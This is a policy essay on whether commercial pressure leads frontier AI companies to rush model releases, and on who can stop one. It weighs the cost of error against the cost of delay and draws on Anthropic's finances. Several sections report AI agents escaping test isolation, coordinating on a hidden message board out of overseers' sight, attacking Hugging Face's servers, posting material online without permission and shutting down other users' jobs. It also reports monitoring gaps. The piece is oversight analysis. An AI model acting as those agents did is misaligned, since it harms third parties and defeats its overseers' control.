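# Profit incentives and the power to stop an unsafe AI release

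## The argument in outline

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Before such a company releases a model for outside use, its staff carry out a safety review, in which they test the model for dangerous abilities, check its safeguards and judge whether it is safe enough to release. The company largely makes this judgment itself, and it has a financial interest in the outcome because it earns little from a model it doesn't release.

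As models improve, a mistaken release can do more harm, and holding a release back costs the company more. Critics worry that a company run for profit may then override its own review unless someone with no stake in the revenue can block the release. The companies' stated aims are little help in judging how serious this worry is. The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes all three companies' mission statements and observes that each purports to "benefit humanity".

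The word "cost" has two meanings in this debate. The cost of error is the harm that follows, whoever bears it, if a company releases a model that proves unsafe. The cost of delay is what the company loses by holding the model back, such as revenue, customers who leave for a rival, and money already committed to data centers. People who speak of rising "stakes" often mean both, although a higher cost of error is a reason to wait and a higher cost of delay is a reason to release.

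### The premises

The argument has four premises.

1. Greater capability raises the cost of error.
2. Greater capability also raises the cost of delay.
3. The company bears most of the cost of delay but only part of the cost of error.
4. The people who decide on releases answer to people who bear the cost of delay, investors above all.

The conclusion is that hasty releases become more likely and more harmful as models improve, unless someone independent holds an effective veto. A veto here is the power to stop a release even when the chief executive wants it to go ahead. It is effective if its holder can use it in practice and keep it from being overridden.

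OpenAI's Astra model shows why the first two premises tend to be true at the same time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That ability would be useful to criminals and to any customer with software to protect, so a company that shelves such a model to avoid the larger danger also gives up a better product.

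Some invented figures show how the premises combine. Suppose three more months of testing would remove a 1 percent chance of a $200 billion accident. The expected saving is $2 billion. Suppose also that the delay would cost the company $1 billion, and that after an accident the company would end up paying a quarter of the damage. Its own expected saving from waiting is then only $500 million, so it releases, although waiting would have been worth it for everyone taken together. (This leaves out what users lose while they wait.)

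Let H be the harm from an accident, q how much a delay reduces the accident's probability, s the share of the harm that the company bears, and D the cost of delay. The company benefits from waiting only if s × q × H is greater than D. Everyone taken together benefits whenever q × H is greater than D. A release is hasty when waiting would benefit everyone taken together but not the company.

If greater capability doubles both H and D, every comparison comes out as before, so haste is no more likely, though it does twice as much harm. The premises show that haste becomes more likely only if the cost of delay grows faster than the company's own share of the harm. That could happen because the money at stake grows faster than the danger, or because the company bears a smaller share of the harm as accidents get bigger. Someone could accept all four premises as worded and still doubt that the cost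 of delay grows faster.

The "unless" in the conclusion is also too narrow, because it leaves out legal liability. An independent veto would limit the damage from an imbalance in the company's accounts by giving the power to block a release to someone who does not answer for those accounts. Heavier liability would reduce the imbalance itself, by raising the company's share of the harm until its interest in waiting matched everyone else's.

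### Where a decision can be made

A company can stop a model at several points, the last of which is release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Research includes both training and testing, which call for separate decisions, so it makes sense to count four stages.

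**Training.** A company decides whether to begin a training run and whether to continue it. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

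A review at this stage should produce a written argument that the run is safe to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a "safety case", the comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk that engineers in other safety-critical industries have to make. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

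**Testing** produces a classification. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff place a model in a risk tier for cyberattack, for biological and other weapons, and for loss of human control, with a rougher approach to harmful manipulation. The framework is concerned with severe harms, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Test results inform the tier, but OpenAI describes the final decision as a holistic judgment on all the evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because staff could not rule that out. Commercial pressure has more room to influence a holistic judgment, in either direction, than it would if test scores alone set the tier.

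Testing a model can harm outsiders before there is any release to veto. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026 the company's models got around the controls isolating them while running with reduced safeguards so that staff could meastheir hacking ability. It says the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models at this stage may not have finished their safety training.

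**Internal deployment.** Next, the company's employees may start using the model. At OpenAI, EconoTimes reported, staff first test whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. If it passes, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. Approval for internal use need not lead to a release, and a company may have a stronger model in-house than any it sells. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an internal model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", an earlier Anthropic model.

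**Release.** The last review draws on further safety tests, alerts from internal use and, for OpenAI's most capable models, outside testing. Under its governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless staff reduce that risk with added safeguards. If they find the risk acceptable, they must write down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would fail. The company also prepares a formal report on the model and publishes details of its assessment, usually in a "system card" at launch. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each release. As of February 2026, it planned to add a broader risk report every three to six months that also examines the safeguards. After launch, a company can still restrict or withdraw a model that turns out worse than the tests suggested.

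Each company sets these rules in its safety framework, a published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of these frameworks by the evaluation group METR, lists commitments to test during training and before and after deployment, and to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic describes its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as voluntary. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

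Even a thorough review cannot stop a release by itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The premise about whom decision-makers answer to concerns the leadership's decision.

### Who has stated the concern

Page Hedley, a lawyer who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018, summarized nearly the whole argument in two sentences in an April 2025 Associated Press interview carried by Newsday. Hedley said OpenAI had increasingly cut corners on safety testing and rushed out products to get ahead of competitors. The costs of such decisions, Hedley said, "will continue to go up as the technology becomes more powerful". Hedley expected that under the corporate structure OpenAI then wanted, the incentives to rush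 would also go up and "there will no longer be anybody really who can tell them ...". The costs Hedley describes are the harm from mistakes, while the incentives to rush come from what the company loses by waiting. Hedley left OpenAI years before ChatGPT, so the remark about cut corners is an informed outsider's judgment.

The interview accompanied *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's planned restructuring. The plan would have moved control from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Ten former OpenAI employees signed the letter, as did the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

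The signatories argued that the restructuring would change whom the directors answered to. Directors of the nonprofit owed a duty to the public, which the attorneys general could enforce. Directors of the new company would have to consider shareholders' financial interests, and only shareholders could sue over how the directors balanced those interests against others. The signatories quoted the concern in OpenAI's Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". They also quoted a remark that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, remembered from 2019, when the company first took on investors: "as a for-profit, too much will happen". They considered formal nonprofit control insufficient and wanted a board with a disinterested majority, relevant expertise, its own staff and budget, and prompt answers from management. OpenAI replied that any change would help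 the public benefit from AI, and it recapitalized later that year on terms different from those the letter opposed.

Tasha McCauley had seen the same problem from the boardroom. She sat on the nonprofit's board from 2018 until November 2023, when she resigned after the board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland watched her video deposition in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company and Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) summarizes Musk's complaint as a betrayal of OpenAI's nonprofit mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, McCauley described growing doubts about whether the board was really overseeing the for-profit business at a time when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". (The reporter inserted "for AI safety" after "stakes", so that reading is partly the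 reporter's.)

McCauley added a point missing from Hedley's version, which is that the structure was meant to resist investors but worked only if the organization's leaders kept the board informed. She said "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board that is not kept informed may have every right to stop a release but never learn that there is a reason to. McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, so she was not a neutral witness. The jury sided with OpenAI, but KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) describes the defense as being that Musk had known of the for-profit plans and sued too late, so the verdict neither supports nor undermines her account of the board.

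By the autumn of 2026 the concern had spread well beyond people who had left OpenAI. After the Hugging Face incident, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Altman about protecting their citizens from "those who prioritize profits over Americans and their safety". They blamed OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe but did not say which, and only unwillingness would support the argument about profit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), granted part of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed entirely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked why the industry should police itself. Altman's position, in Fortune's *Sam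 Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), is that safety and not business pressure must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Few people dispute that principle, but they disagree about whether a chief executive's intention is enough to secure it.

### Good intentions and justified haste

Even a conscientious executive can look at an ambiguous test result, with a rival's launch a week away and investors expecting revenue, and honestly conclude that the evidence is good enough. It doesn't follow that every for-profit company will get the decision wrong. *Not for Private Gain* expressly declined to call it "impossible in principle for a commercial enterprise" to build very advanced AI responsibly, and objected instead that OpenAI had promised a higher standard. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and holds that companies can compete on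 safety. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but says that good practice at one company pulls the others along, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI told the public it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and other models because they did not yet meet its safety standards. Both companies are describing their own restraint. If their accounts are accurate, they show that a for-profit company can wait, which the argument never ruled out, but not how often it will wait when waiting gets more expensive.

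Delay also harms people outside the company. Amodei writes of losing his father to a disease that became curable only a few years later, and warns that holding back AI can leave its development to authoritarian governments. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman credit commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. A fair comparison has to count these losses, and some releases that look hasty will then turn out to be justified. The losses also complicate the remedy, because someone who loses nothing when a model is held back is also biased, toward waiting, and could block a release that would have done far more good than harm.

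## How capability raises the harm from a wrong release

A company deciding whether to release a model has to weigh the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the damage. A 1 percent chance of a $200 billion accident and a 20 percent chance of a $10 billion accident both come to $2 billion. A more capable model may go wrong less often but do more damage when it does.

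Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group of users in April 2026. It considered the model its best-aligned release, meaning the closest to behaving as its developers intended, but also the one that likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Its staff compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but whose clients may be in more danger because they attempt harder climbs. People likewise give a reliable model longer tasks and more access, and they watch it less. The model rarely acted recklessly, but when it did, the consequences tended to be worse than with weaker models. When a researcher asked an early version to end one test job, it shut down similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

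OpenAI's tests of Astra also suggest that the probability of failure can fall. In simulated hacking tasks without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also gave both models prompts designed to trick them into providing forbidden hacking help. Sol failed to refuse 41 percent of these and Astra 8.5 percent, nearly a fivefold improvement. Refusal is only one layer of the defenses, but on that layer alone, the expected harm would still rise if a successful attack with Astra did more than five times the damage of one with Sol. That ratio is hard to know before an attack happens.

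### Damage, reach and reversal

The strongest evidence that a single failure is becoming more damaging comes from cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold. It confirmed the designation on September 1. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than "High". A model can reach the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws unaided, as Astra can, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

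When a model can only assist a hacker, the number of skilled hackers limits the damage. A model that needs no guidance removes much of that limit for anyone who gets past its safeguards, and it can also cause harm with no hacker involved. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No incident so far has come near the scale of that forecast.

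A fault in a released model can cause harm in many places at once because every copy shares it, whereas a thousand employees rarely all make the same mistake on the same day. Greater capability extends this reach because customers give a better model more work and let it into more of their systems. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and described it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable model it had "ever broadly deployed", although it initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

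The harm from a release also depends on whether the company can undo it. A hosted model runs on computers that the company controls, so the company can restrict or withdraw it. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such releases as irreversible, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Published weights help researchers and firms with few resources, but they also let users remove the safeguards, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls relatively easy. If a flaw causes $100 million of damage a month, withdrawing a hosted model after one month limits the total to $100 million, whereas published weights that stay in use for five years bring it to $6 billion.

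Withdrawing a hosted model stops further harm but doesn't repair the harm already done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a harmless example. During an internal test, a model got around its isolation and posted a new training method on a public website as a contest entry. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cite it. If the model had posted a way to break into hospitals, closing the submission would have come just as late.

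Although capability does not itself make weights harder to recall, being unable to recall them does more harm when the model is more capable, because the release permanently puts a more dangerous tool in circulation.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

The most serious incident of 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face, happened before any release. The attackers were copies of several OpenAI models under test, working as agents on separate tasks. A research model for internal use only did most of the damage.

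OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, although the company had meant to keep the agents apart, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

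On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the internal service that hosted the message board. The next day the security team opened an incident, closed a known hole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the board. OpenAI says the leaders handling the response did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. Testing then resumed. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the 2025 open letter, gives the date as July 7. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

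The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and 13. About 700 agents took part, running code on 41 of the company's production servers and copying four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI began stopping the test runs only on July 19, after another alert, and on July 20 it found evidence that its agents were responsible.

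Staff thus had at least three chances to stop or investigate further: in late May, on June 27, and before the restart in July. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its blog post that day used "should" instead of "could". Not For Private Gain argues that the published details strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and questions whether OpenAI was considering only its mission when it made these decisions.

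The published sequence of events doesn't show that anyone continued for commercial reasons. Poor communication is enough to explain the decision to restart, since the team that saw the message board in May didn't make it. An earlier choice had a clearer link to money. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It later found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it watches. Leaving monitors off therefore saves money, although OpenAI says it did so because it had concentrated them on work it considered riskier.

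A veto over release could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had no plan to release the model mainly responsible. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. A release veto can limit the danger from outside use but not the danger from training and testing. European law may have a similar gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only after a company has put a model on the market.

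Preventing this attack would have required someone with the power to stop a test and to refuse its restart. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who holds those powers. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June evaluation continued because nobody thought stopping was necessary, but under the new rule it would stop by default.

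An earlier veto still depends on good tests. Before letting Mythos Preview work as an agent inside the company, Anthropic held it back for a 24-hour review, which found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic later admitted that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first used them internally. Its automated tests could not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the trouble occurred. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It discussed the change in its August 2026 risk report and attributed it to uncertainty created by recent disclosures.

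### Releasing in small steps

If tests miss faults that appear only in use, holding a model back may also delay learning how to make it safe. Under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases a model, learns from how people use it, and improves the safeguards before releasing the next one. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI argued that AI advances gradually, so each model is practice for the next and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Experience gives this some support. After about two years of offering its early models to developers, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what its staff had feared most.

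The March 2025 post started a dispute about GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. OpenAI had at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, then released it in stages over several months. Critics had called the fears overblown, and the model was weak by later standards. OpenAI later attributed the episode to its old belief that very advanced AI would arrive in one jump, which had led it to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

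Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He said the release had been iterative deployment all along, with OpenAI sharing lessons at each step, and was not based on a belief in sudden jumps (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). His larger objection was to the burden of proof he saw in OpenAI's post, under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" and otherwise keep shipping.

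Brundage has the stronger argument about GPT-2. The model proved harmless, but this doesn't show the caution was a mistake, because OpenAI could not have known it beforehand and could not have recalled the weights after release. The public waited a few months for a program that often produced gibberish. People would lose more if a useful model were delayed that long, so we can't use the GPT-2 case to decide how long to hold one back today. OpenAI also said in its post that risks might one day become unacceptable even relative to the benefits, and suggested limiting such a model to trusted users or controlled settings.

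The case for iterative deployment is weaker when each release changes a lot. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the approach works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit that pattern. Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that when capability grows exponentially, a company that waits for visible harm before acting will act too late.

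OpenAI's best recent evidence for small steps comes from the model that posted its method online. A small group of employees was using it under supervision when it began to misbehave in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention of safeguards over the next several weeks. This is a good example of learning from small failures, although only employees had used the model.

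OpenAI published that account on July 20, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The message board that staff noticed in May was also a small failure that did little harm, the kind that developers are supposed to learn from under iterative deployment, but nobody learned from it in time. Releasing in small steps reduces risk only if the people who see a fault can get the next step postponed.

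In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) mathematically model a company's choice between learning by doing, which means scaling up a technology and observing the result, and waiting for evidence to accumulate. Scaling up risks committing irreversibly to something dangerous. Waiting postpones the gains, but it lets the company stay at the lower level if bad news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo favor having a regulator cap how far a company may scale up in each period and revise the cap as it learns more. Their model assumes that nobody can ever scale back down. This assumption fits published weights better than hosted models, for which learning by doing is less risky.

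### Help for defenders and the price of waiting

A model that finds security flaws can help the people who fix them. Two of the flaws that Astra exploited in testing were new, and OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers. Anthropic judged that the promise of Mythos Preview, especially for defense, justified its risks, which appeared manageable. Withholding such a model may not prevent attacks for long. After the July incident, OpenAI predicted that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

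If so, part of the harm would happen anyway, and only the extra or earlier harm counts against the release. But the argument favors giving defenders a head start more than releasing to everyone at once, as publishing the weights would do. Defenders need the time because they have to find a flaw, write a repair and persuade users to install it, while an attacker needs only one system that still has the flaw. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra follow this reasoning by giving the advanced abilities first to a few testers and then to a wider group of defenders.

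Restrictions and delays reduce the benefits everyone else gets from AI. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards can slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Gan estimates how much value customers would lose from a longer delay in development. In one scenario, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then starts its usual development path late and keeps using spare computing power for safety. Customers lose all the value of the service over the first two years and 13 percent of it over five, while the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. If safety research is more productive, the company needs to put it first for only seven and a half months, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years.

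The 75 percent comes from the judgment of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures show how the trade-off works and shouldn't be taken as predictions. In Gan's model, delay reduces the total danger only if somebody uses the time to make the models safer. Otherwise, slowing down leaves the danger of each advance unchanged and adds months in which existing models can do harm.

### When mistakes become too expensive to learn from

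Learning from a mistake is worthwhile when the mistake does less harm than it later helps to prevent. If a limited release does $1 million of damage and exposes a flaw that would otherwise have done $50 million, the public is better off, provided the company compensates the people it hurt. This is true only if there is a later chance to use the lesson, and there would be none after a permanent loss of human control over AI.

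Small monthly risks can add up quickly. The AI Futures Project has suggested, as an example, capping each company's risk of an existential catastrophe at 1 percent a month. Gan calculates that a steady risk of that size comes to about 11 percent over a year. A company could stay within the limit every month and still run a yearly risk too high to accept for the sake of learning from a mistake.

For lesser disasters, a sensible limit is the largest failure that the company could notice, stop and repair. By that standard, experimenting with a hosted chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice may be reasonable, but publishing the weights of a Critical model is not, because the company could neither stop the misuse nor undo the release. The July attack was a borderline case, since OpenAI eventually stopped it and the damage was small, but the company took a week to notice. The damage was far below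 the $1 billion that OpenAI's governance framework treats as severe. The attack Amodei fears would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and he thinks agents could be capable of it by the autumn of 2027.

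## How capability raises the cost of delay

A company that holds back a finished model loses sales from the first week, in return for a smaller chance of an accident that might never have happened. The argument's second premise is that these lost sales grow as models improve. Anthropic is the best company to test this premise on, because it had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

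Two widely repeated figures about Anthropic need correcting. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, gave an early figure for third-quarter revenue. The filed figure is $16.956 billion, up 47 percent from $11.555 billion in the second quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Quarterly revenue was $1.382 billion a year earlier. The third-quarter accounts are unaudited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's amended prospectus, filed a few days later, gives a total of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

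### What a six-week hold would cost

If Anthropic has a new model ready at the start of a quarter and holds it for six weeks, the cost depends on how much of the company's growth would have come from that model. Anthropic attributes its growth to model and product releases that expanded usage, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), but this doesn't show how much any single release adds.

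Between the second and third quarters, average weekly sales rose from about $889 million to $1,304 million. Spread evenly over 13 weeks, that means each week's sales were $32 million higher than the previous week's. We assume sales would keep growing at that pace without a hold.

If all the growth depends on the new model, sales stay flat while the company waits. Compared with releasing on time, the company loses $32 million in sales in the first week, $64 million in the second and $192 million in the sixth, or about $670 million over the six weeks. After the release, sales resume their old pace of growth but remain six weeks behind, so the company loses another $192 million every week until it catches up. If only a quarter of the growth depends on the model, every figure is a quarter as large.

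| When sales catch up | All growth depends on the model | A quarter of growth depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately on release | $0.67 billion | $0.17 billion |
| 13 weeks after the hold began | $2.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| A year after the hold began | $9.5 billion | $2.4 billion |

The cost in the middle row is about 9 percent of the quarter's expected revenue under the first assumption and 2 percent under the second. How quickly sales recover affects the cost even more than how much growth depends on the model, since the cost in the last row is 14 times the cost in the first.

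Anthropic's experience suggests that the first assumption is too strong. In April 2026, the company judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and it did not offer the public a model of that class until June 9. Revenue that quarter still rose by about 144 percent, the fastest growth of the year so far. Other models and limited access to Mythos evidently brought in substantial sales. Sales might have grown faster without the delay, so this doesn't show that waiting cost Anthropic nothing.

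If a hold costs a fixed share of revenue, its dollar cost rose about twelvefold in a year because revenue did. That increase supports the second premise, although better models explain only part of the revenue growth. The cost would not have risen relative to the company's income.

### Why a short lead makes each week dearer

If a developer has no close rival, many customers would wait, and a six-week hold would mostly delay their spending by six weeks. The developer permanently loses some of that spending when a rival is close behind. Shortly before the June release, Anthropic warned that competitors might release similar models within six to 12 months, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*.

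A hypothetical model costs $3 billion to develop and earns an extra $250 million a week until a rival matches it. With a 52-week lead, it earns $13 billion, or $10 billion after development costs. A six-week hold takes away $1.5 billion, or 15 percent of that profit. With a 26-week lead, the profit is only $3.5 billion, and the same hold takes away 43 percent of it. With a 12-week lead, the model would only break even without a hold, so the hold causes a loss. Each week of delay costs $250 million in all three cases, but a shorter lead leaves the company fewer weeks to recover its development costs.

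A week's delay can also cost more if customers tend to stay with the first good model they adopt, because the company then loses their later spending as well. About 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from services that charge by use, EconoTimes reported, and customers who pay by use can often move work to a rival without waiting for a subscription to end. So far they have mostly stayed and spent more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. That figure comes from a boom, however, and doesn't show what those customers would do if Anthropic fell clearly behind. About 250 customers each spent more than $10 million over twelve months, so losing even a few would be noticeable.

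The third quarter is a rough test of how much falling behind hurts Anthropic. Growth slowed from 144 to 47 percent, which Mowshowitz attributes largely to Anthropic's models being less good relative to the competition. Users disliked several of them, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. But Astra came out on September 3, too late to explain most of the quarter, and Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Price cuts and discounts reduced the quarter's growth by about $600 million, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggests that competitors' lower prices may have forced Anthropic to make them. Even so, sales rose by almost half during what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch, so Anthropic could evidently survive falling somewhat behind for a few months.

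The cost of losing customers during a delay depends on the gap between companies. If every company's models improve equally, no company's lead shrinks, but the market grows and each lost customer is worth more. Greater capability therefore raises this cost mainly by increasing how much each customer spends.

A company can also avoid some of this loss by releasing a model with restrictions. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public, it blocked the model's responses in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity and had an older, weaker model answer most of those requests instead. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Customers could still pay for most of what the model could do. Caution often means adding restrictions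 like these, which cost a company less than withholding the model entirely, provided they work.

### Computing capacity already paid for

Of the $895.4 billion in commitments, about $447.5 billion covers periods through 2030, and nearly all the rest covers 2031 to 2045. Some contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the computers. About $213.8 billion is in arrangements that Anthropic may be able to end or that still have unmet conditions. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, an average of roughly $8 billion every six weeks.

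Anthropic owes that $8 billion whether or not it holds a release, so the sum should not be added to the cost of a hold. But the contracts prevent the company from cutting its computing costs when sales fall. Suppose a company loses $100 million in sales because of a hold, and serving those sales would have required $40 million of computing. If it rents by the hour, it saves the $40 million and is $60 million worse off, but if it has a take-or-pay contract, it is $100 million worse off unless it finds another use for the machines, such as safety testing.

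In late 2026 Anthropic had too little computing capacity. It spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Delaying a release at such a time could save money, because the company could rent less at the higher price. Idle machines would become a serious cost later if the long-term capacity arrived without customers to use it.

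The commitments still put pressure on Anthropic to grow. At the third quarter's rate, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due over the year, and Anthropic has staff and other costs to pay, so it has to increase its revenue or draw on its reserves. This pressure doesn't depend on the next model being good. Anthropic signed the contracts expecting better models and higher demand, and if progress stalled it would still owe the money, with less revenue to pay it from.

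### Share price and staff pay

Investors value a fast-growing company largely on the growth they still expect, so even a small delay could lower its share price if they took it as a sign of trouble. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's implied value on prediction markets fell about 4 percent on news that its growth had slowed in the third quarter. The drop is evidence of how investors react to disappointing sales, whatever the cause, but no release had been held back in this case.

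Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when the company announced a six-week delay in training its next model. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks, and the delay took no product away from customers. The rise may have had many causes, but it counts against the idea that investors always punish caution.

Investors also had some warning, because the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation and so cannot consider shareholders alone. But Mowshowitz thought the prospectus as a whole played down how willing Anthropic was to pay real costs for safety. Investors who expected little restraint could still be surprised by a long and expensive hold.

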